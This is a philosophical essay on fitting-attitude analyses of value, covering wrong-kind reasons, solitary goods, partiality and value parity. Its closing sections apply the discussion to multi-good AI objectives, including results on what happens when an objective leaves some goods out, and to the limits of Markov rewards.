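A joke can be funny even though it would be wrong to laugh at it. Someone who concludes that an emotion doesn't fit its object because it would be wrong to feel it commits what Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson call the moralistic fallacy. They also describe a rich and generous friend who will stop giving you presents if he suspects that you envy him. You have a selfish reason not to envy his possessions, and perhaps a moral one, since it seems wrong to be pained by a friend's good fortune, but neither reason makes his possessions less enviable.

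D'Arms and Jacobson's argument requires only that some jokes are both funny and wrong to laugh at, and most people can think of one. Cruelty sometimes spoils a joke, but when it does, the joke is less funny because of its content, not because laughing would be wrong.

These examples also cause trouble for Persson's test. You may stop being amused by a joke as soon as you realise that it is offensive, without having to work on yourself, while still thinking that it is funny. So we can sometimes respond directly to a reason of the wrong kind. Persson could say that the realisation only causes the change and that you don't reason your way to it, but this distinction is hard to draw without already knowing which reasons bear on whether the joke is funny.

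Jonathan Way proposed a different test, which Nye also discusses. If the demon wants you to desire an odd number of hairs, and you can form that desire only by first wanting everything to be asymmetrical, then the threat gives you the same kind of reason for that first desire too. Reasons of the right kind don't carry over in this way. For example, an outcome may be fitting to want because it would make Bugsy happy. If you hate Bugsy, you may be able to want it only after coming to admire the people he admires, but that doesn't make those people fitting to admire.

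Way's test works for threats and bribes but fails for moral reasons. Suppose you can stop being amused by a racist joke only by being amused by an unfunny sexist one. The moral reason against the first amusement gives you no moral reason for the second. Because the reason doesn't carry over, the test wrongly counts it as relevant to whether the racist joke is funny.

### Accuracy

Perhaps the right reasons for an attitude are those that show it to be accurate. Envying a friend seems to involve seeing him as having something valuable, and seeing your lack of it as reflecting badly on you. His wealth is relevant to whether this is accurate, but his touchiness about being envied is not.

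This proposal can also explain some disagreements about what is enviable. Nye imagines a warrior who greatly enjoyed his life and killed a record number of people in wars of conquest. We may think his enjoyment makes his life enviable and the killing is a moral reason not to envy him. Other warriors, who despise pleasure, may think the killing makes his life enviable and the pleasure is a reason not to envy him. The two groups can agree about what envy is while disagreeing about what is worth having.

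It is difficult to say how other attitudes present their objects. The obvious suggestion that desire presents an outcome as good makes the account circular, because an outcome is then good when it is fitting to desire, fitting to desire when the desire is accurate, and the desire is accurate when the outcome is good. Even the description of envy mentions something valuable, so anyone who wants to explain every kind of value by fitting attitudes has more to explain. D'Arms and Jacobson have described shame as presenting its object as a social disability, but they admit that "shameful" would be more accurate, though less informative.

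### Taking fittingness as basic

McHugh and Way treat fittingness as basic, so they don't need a test to separate the right kind of reasons for valuing something from the wrong kind. Even if a threat requires you to value some mud, the mud doesn't merit being valued. Similarly, an offensive joke can merit amusement that we ought not to feel.

This gives the right answer in every case so far, but Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen worry that it is uninformative. If we can tell that mud doesn't merit being valued only because we already know it is worthless, we have gained little by explaining its worthlessness in terms of merit. The worry is less serious for amusement and belief, where we can judge what fits without relying on any view about what is good.

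Rowland denies that supporters of fittingness are better placed than supporters of reasons. This has some merit, because if supporters of fittingness can treat it as basic, supporters of reasons can do the same with being a reason of the right kind, and neither then has to provide a test. But "the right kind of reason" sounds like something that still needs explaining, whereas we already talk about what people and things deserve.

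Another objection is that fittingness doesn't matter enough, since stopping the world from exploding is far more important than having fitting attitudes. The blog post *fittingness and normativity* (2014) replies that this is a claim about which attitudes are fitting, because it is fitting to care more about saving the world than about things like having true beliefs. If so, then when the demon threatens you, it is fitting to want to value the mud, but not to value it. This is close to Persson's view of the case, but doesn't include his claim that the threat is no reason to value the mud.

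### Happy egrets and nobody to value them

The demon example is supposed to show that we can have reason to value something worthless. In *No good fit*, Bykvist (2009) argues that, conversely, some things are good but can't be fitting to favour, because favouring them would be impossible or irrational. His best-known example is a world with happy egrets but no past, present or future agents.

In *Fitting Attitudes and Solitary Goods*, Orsi explains how the argument depends on what favouring is. If favouring is intentionally bringing something about, nobody could favour this state, because doing so would put an agent in it. If favouring is taking pleasure in something you believe to be real, we can change the example to a world that never contains any believers. Anyone who believed this world was real would make that belief false by holding it. Such pleasure would be irrational, and Bykvist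 infers that it can't be fitting.

Defenders of the account can reply that only the egrets' happiness is good and that the absence of agents is irrelevant, since we can certainly be pleased that some egrets are happy. This reply limits the account to basic goods, so the account no longer explains the value of lives, outcomes and whole worlds, which get much of their value from what they contain. Bykvist considers this too great a loss, and he is right if the aim is to explain what makes outcomes good.

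Orsi's own reply is that we can take pleasure in the thought of the egrets' world as a mere possibility, without believing that it is real or imagining ourselves living there. Anyone who agrees with Bykvist that the world would be good has presumably done something like this. Orsi replies in the same way to Jonathan Dancy's example of a person who dies suddenly and alone, too far away for anyone to know. Perhaps nobody in that person's world can grieve, but it is fitting for us to be saddened when we imagine the death.

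Rowland similarly argues that people in other possible worlds have reasons to favour the happiness of a bird in a world without rational beings. Alternatively, we could say that something is good if it would be fitting for anyone present to value it. Elliott (2017), in *Reasons, Dispositions, and Value*, revises Scanlon's account in terms of dispositions, so that there can be value in worlds without reasons. In the same way, sugar is soluble even if it is never put in water. Orsi is wary of proposals that add observers, because a death that someone witnesses is no longer the solitary death we wanted to evaluate.

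### An actual evil that nobody can regret

Hurtig (2018), in *The fitting attitudes analysis of value*, accepts Orsi's reply for imaginary worlds but thinks it fails for ours. There is probably some important truth, p, that nobody will ever think of. It seems bad that p is true and nobody ever has any attitude towards it. We can regret that there are such truths in general, but we can't regret this particular case, because we would have to think of p to do so.

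Only someone in another possible world could respond to it. Hurtig asks how that person could pick out our world from the others in which the same thing happens, since nothing connects their world to ours. This question doesn't arise for Orsi's imagined egrets, because any world that fits the description will do.

A defender could say that it would be good for us to know p, but that our ignorance is neutral, not bad. Hurtig answers that on a fitting-attitude account, something is neutral if it is fitting to be indifferent to it. Indifference is an attitude and differs from never having considered something, so the problem remains.

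Hurtig presents this as a challenge rather than a refutation, and it assumes that a response can be fitting only if someone could have it. This is plausible for what people ought to do, because there is little point in requiring the impossible. It is less plausible for merit, since a funny joke doesn't seem to stop meriting amusement when nobody is left who could understand it. Those who explain value by merit can therefore resist the challenge more easily than those who explain it by reasons meant to guide us.

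### A good that valuing would destroy

Andrew Reisner describes something that is good as long as nobody in its world values it, but becomes bad once anyone does. We might imagine egrets under a spell that makes their lives miserable if anyone around them values those lives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Reisner thinks it can't be fitting for anyone in that world to value the thing, even while it is good.

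Unlike with the ordinary egrets, it doesn't help to ask how people would respond if they were there, because people may already be there. If they valued the egrets' lives, those lives would be bad. Orsi, Way and Rowland can still say that it is fitting for us to value those lives from outside, since the spell doesn't react to us. Reisner also objects to this reply, and Rowland has answered his objections at length.

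The argument also assumes that it can be fitting for you to value something only if it would still be fitting to value once you valued it. Reisner accepts this principle, but Rowland rejects it. A similar principle seems right for belief. If you have no beliefs about the moon, you can't correctly believe that you have none, because that belief would itself be about the moon. But wanting is different, since you can sensibly want to be unselfconscious at a party even if wanting it makes you self-conscious. The spell seems more like a demon's threat, in that it gives you a good reason to avoid valuing the egrets' lives but doesn't affect whether they merit being valued.

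### The drowning friend

Your friend and a stranger are both drowning, and you can rescue only one. If everything else is equal, the two rescues seem equally good. But it seems fitting for you to prefer that your friend survives. Ewing noticed this problem in 1939.

It seems fitting for you to prefer your friend's rescue to a stranger's. This is a problem for the view that one outcome is better than another when it is fitting for everyone to prefer it. On this view your friend's rescue isn't better, because strangers have no reason to share your preference. But if two outcomes are equally good only when it is fitting for everyone to favour them equally, the two rescues aren't equally good either. The conflict is sharper if your friend, once rescued, would catch a slight cold. The stranger's rescue is then slightly better, yet it hardly seems fitting for you to prefer it.

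Olson treats this as another reason of the wrong kind. He accepts that friendship gives you a reason for your preference but denies that it makes the preference fitting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions two grounds for doubt. Many people who deny that the demon's threat is a reason to value mud would find it hard to deny that friendship is a reason to prefer a friend's rescue. The friendship also seems to merit the preference, whereas the threat doesn't make the mud merit anything. The second point is more damaging, because someone who felt no preference would seem to be failing to respond properly to a friend, and we wouldn't say that of someone who failed to value mud.

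A better reply is that partial preferences can be fitting without determining how good outcomes are. Rowland explains being good simpliciter by reasons that everyone has, whatever they care about and whoever they are connected to. Your friendship may then still give you a reason to prefer one outcome, but it doesn't affect which outcome is better. Orsi similarly proposes that the better outcome is the one it would be fitting to favour from behind a veil of ignorance, where your friendship with one of the people doesn't count.

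Orsi needs the veil for other cases too. It may be fitting to feel more upset about a recent accident than about the Punic Wars, or about a hundred people who really died yesterday than about a hundred and one who might have. Bykvist objects that we can't be ignorant of everything the veil is supposed to hide. Someone who imagines a world without believers, for example, must know that it isn't their own. Orsi replies that we only have to disregard such facts, not forget them. A judge in a music competition can know that one of the players is her daughter and still mark them all fairly.

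This reply would be circular if we had to disregard whatever has no bearing on value. But Orsi can describe the facts we should disregard as relations between the person responding and the outcome, such as friendship or distance in time, without mentioning value. He allows that exactly which facts to disregard still needs to be worked out, and according to the encyclopedia no solution to the problem of partiality has won wide acceptance.

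### Rankings relative to each person

Michael Smith avoids the problem by giving up the assumption that betterness is the same for everyone. On this view, your friend's rescue is better relative to you, and the stranger's is better relative to the stranger's mother. This doesn't mean that your friend's rescue is better for you, since you might gain nothing from it.

Some consequentialists use such rankings to explain duties that seem to conflict with their theory. If each person ought to bring about the outcome that is best relative to them, parents can have a duty to save their own children first. This can also explain why you shouldn't kill one person to stop someone else from killing two. The outcome in which you are a killer may be worse relative to you, even if fewer people die.

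Mark Schroeder and others doubt that we understand what "better relative to you" means. With a fitting-attitude account, we can define an outcome as better relative to you when it is fitting for you, given who you are, to prefer it. The drawback is that if you call one rescue better and the stranger's mother calls the other better, you aren't contradicting each other. Most philosophers still think that betterness is neutral between people. We can accept both kinds of ranking, but the neutral one still needs an explanation like Rowland's or Orsi's.

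### What makes a response favourable?

Ross had a second objection to Ewing, besides the one about admiring a thing for its goodness. He thought that to admire something is partly to think it good. If so, saying that a thing is good because it merits admiration amounts to saying that it is good because it merits being thought good, which doesn't explain what goodness is.

Ewing again answered that we can admire a rescuer without first thinking the rescue good. D'Arms and Jacobson support him by arguing more generally that emotions don't require value judgments. You may still envy a celebrity after deciding that fame isn't worth having, which would be puzzling if envy were partly the judgment that fame is worth having.

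The word "fitting" may introduce a second circularity. If calling a response fitting just means that it is valuable to have it, the account again uses value to explain value. An account avoids this problem if it uses Ewing's "ought" instead or treats fittingness as a basic relation.

But even if Ewing was right about admiration, he didn't explain what all the favourable responses on his list have in common, a question that Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen raise. Protecting something is a favourable response, for example, but pondering it is not. We can't say that favourable responses are the ones that good things merit, because that would explain goodness in terms of itself.

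Perhaps favourable responses all involve some motivation to promote or preserve their objects. This fits protection and desire, but not being glad that a forest survived a fire long ago, since there may be nothing left to do about it. David Wiggins accepts the circle of explaining value by responses and responses by value, and thinks that we can still learn from it. That is reasonable on the no-priority view, which treats neither as more basic, but not for someone who claims to explain value by responses.

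Another option is to define good outcomes by a single response, as those that merit desire. We would then need no general account of favourable responses. Critics object that we should respect persons rather than desire them, but this objection matters less for outcomes, which are the sort of thing people want or prefer. We would still have to say what desire is without mentioning goodness.

Bykvist's argument is strongest here because it connects the problems. If favouring an outcome means judging or experiencing it as good, the account is circular. If it means pursuing the outcome, or taking pleasure in it while believing it to be real, the account can't explain the value of the egrets' world. If it means having feelings about an imagined outcome, those feelings may vary with our distance from it in ways that its value does not. Orsi's veil is a promising answer to the last problem, but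 it works only if the pleasure we take in imagining the egrets doesn't already consist in seeing their happiness as good.

### Which versions the objections reach

The demon objection applies to versions that appeal to reasons or to what we ought to value, whether they try to explain goodness in general or only specific values such as being admirable. People who think they understand fittingness without further explanation can answer the objection directly by treating fittingness as basic.

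The egrets and Reisner's example apply to both kinds of account of goodness simpliciter, but they have much less force against accounts of specific values. We can easily believe that happiness would be good in a world without anyone to value it, but it is hard to see how anything could be shameful in a world without shame. Partiality is a problem for accounts that explain which outcomes are better by what it is fitting for anyone to prefer, but not for accounts that make betterness relative to each person.

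Circularity is most serious for accounts that explain goodness by a long and open list of favourable responses. The restricted account that D'Arms and Jacobson defend is safer, because we can recognise basic emotions independently of the values they fit. But it avoids most of these objections by leaving the goodness of outcomes unexplained. An account that also explains the goodness of outcomes would do best to treat fittingness as basic, include responses to imagined outcomes and disregard personal ties. It would still need to explain what it is to favour an outcome.

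## What fitting attitudes imply for the ranking of outcomes

Explaining value by fitting responses does not settle which outcomes are good. Sidgwick and Brentano both explained goodness this way, but Sidgwick thought that only pleasure was good, while Brentano counted insight too. A hedonist and a pluralist can therefore agree about what goodness is and still disagree about what it is fitting to value. To resolve that disagreement, they have to compare cases, as Ross did with his pairs of universes.

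But the account can affect the structure of a ranking, because it lets us draw conclusions about value from facts about attitudes. For example, two reasonable people who know the same facts may have opposite preferences between two outcomes. If betterness consists in fitting preference, then perhaps neither outcome is better.

### Betterness as fitting preference

Brentano held that one good is better than another when it is correct to prefer it for its own sake. In 2004 Joshua Gert added that a preference can be permissible without being required of everyone, since we rarely think that our preferences are the only rational ones. In *Value Relations*, Rabinowicz (2008) develops this into a general account of comparisons, which starts from all the preference orderings of some options that are permissible for someone who knows what the options are like.

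- **Better:** x is better than y if every permissible ordering ranks x above y.
- **Equally good:** x and y are equally good if every permissible ordering ranks them level.
- **On a par:** x and y are on a par if some permissible orderings rank x above y and others rank y above x.
- **Incomparable:** x and y are incomparable if every permissible ordering has a gap between them, neither preferring one nor treating them as level.

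Suppose that only two orderings are permissible. One gives pleasure and knowledge equal weight, and the other counts knowledge double.

| Outcome | Pleasure | Knowledge | Equal weights | Knowledge counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant plus | 101 | 0 | 101 | 101 |
| Pleasant | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Mixed | 49 | 49 | 98 | 147 |

Both orderings rank Pleasant plus above Pleasant, so Pleasant plus is better than Pleasant. But the first ordering ranks Mixed below both and the second ranks it above both, so Mixed is on a par with each of them. The extra unit of pleasure improves Pleasant without making it better than Mixed, just as an extra $1,000 improved the legal career without making it better than the philosophical one.

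The model needs only the orderings, not the numbers. But Rabinowicz (2011), in *Value Relations – Old Wine in New Barrels*, suggests that opposite preferences may be permissible because several ways of weighing the relevant considerations are equally justified. If only one weighting is permissible, there are no cases of parity. If every positive weighting is permissible, one outcome is better than another only when it is at least as good in both respects and better in one, a case Strong Pareto already covers. The model doesn't determine how wide the permissible range is between these extremes, so a pluralist who accepts it still has to argue about which weightings are reasonable.

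Broome could treat the two weightings as ways of making "better" precise and say that it is indeterminate whether Pleasant is better than Mixed. On Rabinowicz's model, it is definitely false that Pleasant is better.

One objection is that we can't consistently prefer Pleasant to Mixed while judging them to be on a par. If preferring something involves judging it better, the model makes false judgments permissible. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Values Compared*, suggests that preferring may be more like seeing something as better, in the way that we can see a stick in water as bent while knowing it is straight. This makes the preference consistent with the judgment, but it is odd to call a preference fitting if it resembles an illusion. A better reply is that someone can give pleasure and knowledge equal weight, prefer Pleasant for that reason, and accept that another weighting would have been just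 as reasonable.

### Why a range for each outcome is not enough

In Gert's simpler model, each option has a range of permissible strengths of preference, and one option is better than another if the weakest permissible preference for it is stronger than the strongest permissible preference for the other. Options with overlapping ranges can be on a par.

A fourth outcome, Mixed plus, shows why this fails. It has 49 units of pleasure and 50 of knowledge, for a total of 99 with equal weights and 149 when knowledge counts double. It is therefore better than Mixed but on a par with Pleasant and Pleasant plus.

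No set of ranges can represent all four outcomes. The weakest permissible preference for Pleasant plus must be stronger than the strongest for Pleasant, and the same holds for Mixed plus and Mixed. If the strongest permissible preference for Pleasant is at least as strong as the strongest for Mixed, the ranges wrongly imply that Pleasant plus is better than Mixed. If it is weaker, they wrongly imply that Mixed plus is better than Pleasant.

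Rabinowicz gives this argument using trips to Australia and South Africa. He thinks the mistake is to consider each outcome separately. If it is permissible to favour Pleasant with any strength from 10 to 30, the range for Pleasant plus might be 11 to 31. These ranges overlap almost entirely, yet nobody should favour Pleasant more than Pleasant plus. Separate ranges can't rule that out, so we need a rule about which combinations of attitudes are permissible.

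### What happens to the ranking

In Rabinowicz's model, we cannot define "better" in terms of "at least as good as" in the usual way. Suppose that some permissible orderings rank x above y and all the others rank them equally. Then it seems that x is at least as good as y and that y is not at least as good as x. But x isn't better, because it is permissible to be indifferent between them.

There are many such intermediate cases. Given two options x and y, we can prefer x, prefer y, be indifferent or have no preferential attitude at all, and each of these attitudes may be permissible or not. Since at least one must be permissible, there are 2<sup>4</sup> − 1 = 15 possible relations between the options. Rabinowicz doesn't claim that we can find real examples of them all.

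The model also affects what we may choose. Suppose now that one permissible ordering counts pleasure double and the other counts knowledge double. An outcome with 100 units of pleasure and no knowledge totals 200 on the first ordering and 100 on the second. An outcome with 100 units of knowledge and no pleasure totals 100 on the first and 200 on the second. A third outcome, with 40 units of each, totals 120 on both.

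Neither of the other outcomes ranks above the third on both orderings, so the third is maximal and Sen's view allows us to choose it. Rabinowicz tentatively proposes a stricter test, on which an option is worth choosing only if some permissible ordering ranks nothing above it. The third outcome fails this test. That seems right, because anyone whose preferences match either ordering would prefer one of the other outcomes to it.

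Betterness is transitive in the model because Rabinowicz requires every permissible ordering to be transitive. If every ordering ranks x above y and y above z, then every ordering ranks x above z. In 2008 he admitted a weakness in this explanation. Many philosophers think "better" is transitive because of what the word means, but he understood preferences as dispositions to choose, and a person whose choices are cyclical may be irrational without contradicting the meaning of any word.

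In the 2011 paper, Rabinowicz therefore treats preferring x to y as favouring x to a greater degree. Preferences are then transitive because "greater" is. But he discusses an example from Johan Brännmark in which a comparison goes in a circle: 9 p.m. is later than 3 p.m., and 3 a.m. is later than 9 p.m., but 3 p.m. is later than 3 a.m. Rabinowicz still finds it very plausible that "greater" and "better" are transitive by their meaning. However, if what matters about an outcome depends on what we compare it with, someone could deny that we should favour it to the same degree in every comparison. The revision therefore makes transitivity more secure only for people who already accept that this degree stays the same.

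### Love, respect, awe and use

People love their children, respect strangers, feel awe at mountains and use tools. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elizabeth Anderson and Christine Swanton argue that only pluralism can explain why such different responses are appropriate. If things differed only in how much of a single value they had, a more valuable thing would call for a stronger response, but it is hard to see why it would call for love instead of use. Scanlon also holds that valuable things give us reasons to do more than promote them.

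A monist can reply that the right response to a thing depends on more than how valuable it is. As Rabinowicz points out, we can admire a person but not a state of affairs, and rejoice that something has happened but not rejoice in a person. These differences come from the kinds of thing we are responding to. Swanton herself says that the right response also depends on how a thing is related to us. Your child merits a love from you that the child doesn't merit from a stranger, though the child's value is the same in both cases. A monist who accepts a fitting-attitude account can also explain value by something that all favourable responses share, or by a single response such as desire.

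This reply is convincing for outcomes, because we don't love an outcome or use it as a tool. Anderson and Swanton show that there are many ways to value things, but a hedonist could agree and still say that only pleasure makes one outcome preferable to another. To show that there are several basic goods, we still need cases in which two outcomes contain equal pleasure but one merits preference over the other.

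Anderson also argues that we can choose rationally between goods without ranking them, by giving each its due. For example, parents don't love their children as an "aggregate child collective", so they would not sacrifice one child to benefit another. But sometimes we can't give everyone their due. In the novel *Sophie's Choice*, a mother must choose which of her two children to save. Perhaps she ought neither to prefer one child's survival nor to be indifferent, which on Rabinowicz's model would make the outcomes incomparable. He doubts that they are, because morality, rather than the value of the outcomes, seems to forbid these attitudes. An outsider could reasonably think the two outcomes equally bad.

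Rabinowicz found incomparability easier to explain once he came to treat preference as a difference in degrees of favouring. We admire both Isaac Newton and Mother Teresa, but in such different ways that it may make no sense to ask which we admire more. It may also be impossible to compare how much we like one thing with how much we admire another, though he allows that we can favour something we admire greatly more than something we only mildly like.

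### Ross on admiration and satisfaction

Ross thought virtue and pleasure can't be compared because they merit different responses. In *The Nature of Goodness*, a chapter of *Foundations of Ethics* (1939, Gifford Archives), he observes that we admire conscientious acts and good reasoning, but not the mere feeling of pleasure, and that enjoying something doesn't make anyone a better person. Innocent pleasure instead merits satisfaction from other people.

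Ross concludes that "good" has two senses. Another person's innocent pleasure is good in the sense that it is right to take satisfaction in it. Virtue is good in a sense that he thinks we can't define, though we can point to it by saying that virtue merits admiration. He therefore accepts a fitting-attitude account of the goodness of pleasure but not of the goodness of virtue.

Ross had earlier ranked any virtue above any pleasure on a single scale. He later thought this impossible, because on a shared scale enough pleasure for enough people would outweigh a little virtue, and he couldn't believe that it would. Once he distinguished two senses of "good", virtue and pleasure no longer shared a scale, so their goodness could not be compared. He added that we can still believe the duty to produce virtue always comes before the duty to produce pleasure.

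On this view, if one outcome contains more virtue and another more pleasure, virtue's priority does not make the first outcome better, but we may still have a duty to bring it about. Virtue's priority now applies to duty instead of goodness, and is no easier to accept. It would still forbid curing a disease that affects millions if the cure made one person slightly less generous.

What is good in the second sense also depends on who is judging. A person's pleasure is good from other people's point of view but not from their own. If two outcomes differ only in whether you or I enjoy an evening, we should rank them in opposite ways, while a third person can count either pleasure as good.

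Ross also makes a concession that undermines his claim that virtue and pleasure are incomparable. He says that admirable activities merit satisfaction too, which makes them "doubly good". He also holds that things good in the same sense can be compared, so we can ask whether a brave act merits more satisfaction than a million people's enjoyment. That is very close to the comparison he wanted to avoid. It is also the comparison we need to rank outcomes, if Rabinowicz is right that we can't admire states of affairs. An outcome can merit satisfaction or regret, and both virtue and pleasure can contribute to that. Comparing their contributions may be difficult, but the distinction between admiration and satisfaction doesn't show that it is impossible.

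### Attitudes to wholes

Chisholm and Noah Lemos developed an approach on which a state's intrinsic value depends on the attitude we should have when we contemplate that state alone. Lemos thinks we should favour John's being pleased if that is all we consider, but disfavour his being pleased at Mary's pain. These attitudes are consistent because they have different objects, just as you can be glad that a friend has written to you and sorry that the letter contains bad news.

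Considering the state by itself also excludes irrelevant reasons, such as a demon's threat or a promise to prefer the worse of two states.

We are less likely to expect a whole's value to equal the sum of its parts' values if we think of value as meriting a response than if we think of it as a quantity that things contain. We don't work out how funny a joke is by adding up the amusement that each of its words merits. But the fitting-attitude account does not prove that there are organic unities. Brentano combined it with a principle of summation, and Zimmerman denies that John's being pleased, considered by itself, merits any attitude at all.

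Rabinowicz's model also leaves this open. Every permissible ordering might rank John's being pleased above his feeling nothing, and also rank his being pleased at Mary's pain below his feeling nothing about it. The model requires each ordering to be transitive, but it has no rule for deriving a whole's position from the positions of its parts. Anyone who accepts additivity or Independence has to add it as a restriction on which preferences are permissible.

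Ideally, then, we would rank outcomes by considering each as a whole, but nobody can contemplate every detail of an outcome. Rabinowicz assumes that people know the options they are comparing, and admits that it is hard to say how much they need to know. Complete knowledge may be impossible, and requiring them to know how valuable the options are would make the account circular. In practice we compare large parts of outcomes and assume that the details we leave out would not reverse our preference. That assumption could be wrong in John's case if we left out what he is pleased about.

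### Respecting and promoting

Wanting an outcome usually gives us some reason to bring it about. But respecting someone doesn't mean wanting there to be more people or more respect in the world. We might therefore leave respect out of the ranking of outcomes, or include it by counting it as good that people treat one another with respect.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an example of Ross's in which you can keep a promise to Edward and produce 100 units of good for him, or break it and produce 101 for James. Most people think you should keep the promise, but a theory that tells us to produce the most good seems to favour James. Some consequentialists reply that keeping a promise is good in itself, and they include this value in the outcome. If it is worth 10 units, keeping the promise produces 110 in total, so their theory also favours keeping it.

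But suppose the only way to prevent two other people from breaking similar promises is to break your own. Two kept promises are worth 20 and one is worth 10, so if everything else is equal, on their theory you should break yours. Similarly, if the only relevant difference is the number of killings, a ranking that treats every killing as equally bad favours killing one person to stop someone else from killing two. We could avoid these results by making the ranking relative to each person, but then it would no longer rank outcomes as better or worse simpliciter.

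Ross gives another reason not to explain the duty to keep promises by the goodness of keeping them. A good observer takes satisfaction in the happiness of virtuous people even if nobody had a duty to make them happy. But if the observer takes satisfaction in someone receiving a promised service, it is because the promise created a duty to provide it. On a fitting-attitude account, kept promises may therefore merit satisfaction and so improve an outcome, but their goodness can't explain the duty to keep them if it depends on that duty.

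The account allows us to treat the value of persons differently from the value of outcomes. A bystander should prefer one killing to two, because two killings would be worse. But each potential victim also merits respect, which may make it wrong to kill that person even to bring about the better outcome.

This works only if preferring an outcome is different from being disposed to choose it. If they were the same, then whenever you ought not to kill one person to prevent two killings, you ought to prefer the outcome with two killings. That outcome would then be better. Rabinowicz could exclude this result because he doesn't think moral requirements should determine which preferences are fitting. His later account avoids it more directly, since it allows you to favour an outcome more and still refuse to bring it about.

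On this view, disrespectful acts make outcomes worse, and respect limits what we may do to prevent them. Consequentialists will object that it is puzzling to forbid one killing that would prevent two others. The fitting-attitude account shows that we can consistently accept both the ranking and the prohibition, but it doesn't explain why respect for one person should count for more than a better outcome.

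## Writing several goods into an objective to be optimised

People can weigh pleasure against knowledge without a formula, and if they have overlooked some third good, they may remember it before they act. Designers of AI systems often have to decide in advance which goods count and how to weigh them. Many systems use a function, called the objective, to score possible results, and search for results that score highly. If outcomes are good in several ways, the function has to reflect all of them and how they combine.

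### Goods missing from the objective

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* is an early and well-known statement of the danger of leaving one good out of an objective. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has almost every human value except our dislike of repetition, so it replays one excellent experience until the end of time. Another mind pursues the feelings of discovery and love without caring whether it has discovered or loved anything, as if it were in an experience machine. He concludes that human value has more than one dimension whose loss alone would make the future worthless.

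Pluralism alone doesn't support this conclusion. If pleasure and variety are separate goods whose values add up, the endless replay still has all the value of its pleasure, and a hedonist might see nothing wrong with it. Yudkowsky's judgment makes more sense if the future is an organic unity, with most of its value depending on having pleasure and variety together.

But leaving a good out of the objective can be disastrous even when values add up, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their model, a person cares about several goods that compete for limited resources, and more of any good is better. A system maximises an objective that includes only some of these goods.

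Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Overall value is the sum of the four amounts. The squares of the amounts can total at most 100, so each further unit of a good uses more resources than the one before. Well-being is very hard to measure, and the designers put only revenue and engagement into the objective. Suppose no amount can fall below zero and the site starts with plenty of diversity and well-being.

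| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Score on the objective | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest score | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The score keeps rising, but overall value rises only to 20 and then falls below its starting point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system settles on a final state, every omitted good is at its minimum in that state. If an omitted good were above its minimum, the system could move resources from it to a listed good and score higher. In this example the minimum is zero, but well-being can presumably fall much further, into misery. Under certain conditions, if an omitted good can fall far enough, maximising an incomplete objective eventually pushes overall value below any given level.

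The main condition is, roughly, that any change to the world becomes impossible or bad if taken far enough. This tends to hold when each further unit of a good adds less value or takes more resources than the last. It fails if the four goods draw on a budget of 20 units at a constant rate, because the system could move every unit from diversity to revenue and the total would still be 20.

The result doesn't depend on pluralism either. The four goods could be four sources of pleasure, and a hedonist who left one out would have the same problem. Pluralists have more goods to list, and so more that they could leave out. *Complexity of Value*, a wiki entry on why it is hard to specify what we want from AI, illustrates this with Frankena's long list of things that people value for their own sake, which includes health, knowledge, friendship and beauty.

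One remedy is to make the system leave the omitted goods as they are. On the website this prevents harm but also prevents any improvement, because keeping diversity and well-being at 7 already uses 98 of the 100 units of resources. Goods that nobody has identified are also hard to protect.

The other remedy is to keep revising the objective. Revenue and engagement are the right goods to list at the start, when a little more of either takes very few resources. Once all four goods reach 5, there is nothing more to gain and the designers should stop the system. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that revision can guarantee improvement if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to respond. But the designers must also notice when well-being has become more important than revenue, which is difficult if they left well-being out because they couldn't measure it.

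Revision can even make things worse if it relies on data that the system has distorted. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) gives the example of software that allocates police patrols to reduce crime. Areas that had too many patrols in the past have more arrests, and models trained on those arrests then send even more police there.

### Rewards for steps and the value of wholes

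In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible, usually receiving some at each step. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of these rewards, a claim known as the reward hypothesis. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) remarks that whether this is true depends on what we mean by "goals and purposes".

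Designers usually use a Markov reward, which depends only on the current situation and action. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that some tasks have no matching Markov reward. One is to walk across a grid always in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Another, given two situations and two actions, is to choose a different action in each situation.

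The second task resembles Chisholm's preference for variety. Suppose a system chooses a painting or some music in the morning and again in the afternoon, and the best days have one of each. Let the morning rewards be p₁ and m₁, and the afternoon rewards p₂ and m₂. The two varied days score p₁ + m₂ and m₁ + p₂, while the two repetitive days score p₁ + p₂ and m₁ + m₂. Both pairs have the same total, p₁ + p₂ + m₁ + m₂. So if both varied days get the highest possible score, both repetitive days must get it too.

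Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable behaviours, 200 at a time, for small simulated environments, most with four situations and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some sets had no matching reward, and the share with one fell as the acceptable behaviours became less alike. They also give an efficient procedure for finding a suitable reward or showing that none exists.

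The difficulty disappears if rewards can depend on the past. After a morning painting worth 10, the system could receive 9 for music but only 4 for a second painting. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that this always works when we can assign a value to every history, meaning everything that has happened so far. The reward for each step is the change it makes to that value, so the rewards add up to the value of the whole. But we have to know the values of the wholes first, as with Brown's additive values for propositions. The system may also need a complete memory of the past to work out its rewards.

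Bowling and colleagues show that this is possible exactly when the ranking of histories, and of gambles between them, is complete and transitive and satisfies two conditions about chance, independence and continuity. Independence here requires that if A is at least as good as B, then an even chance of A or C is at least as good as an even chance of B or C. This is a different condition from the Independence of earlier sections. Organic unities don't violate it, because A and C are alternatives and never form a whole.

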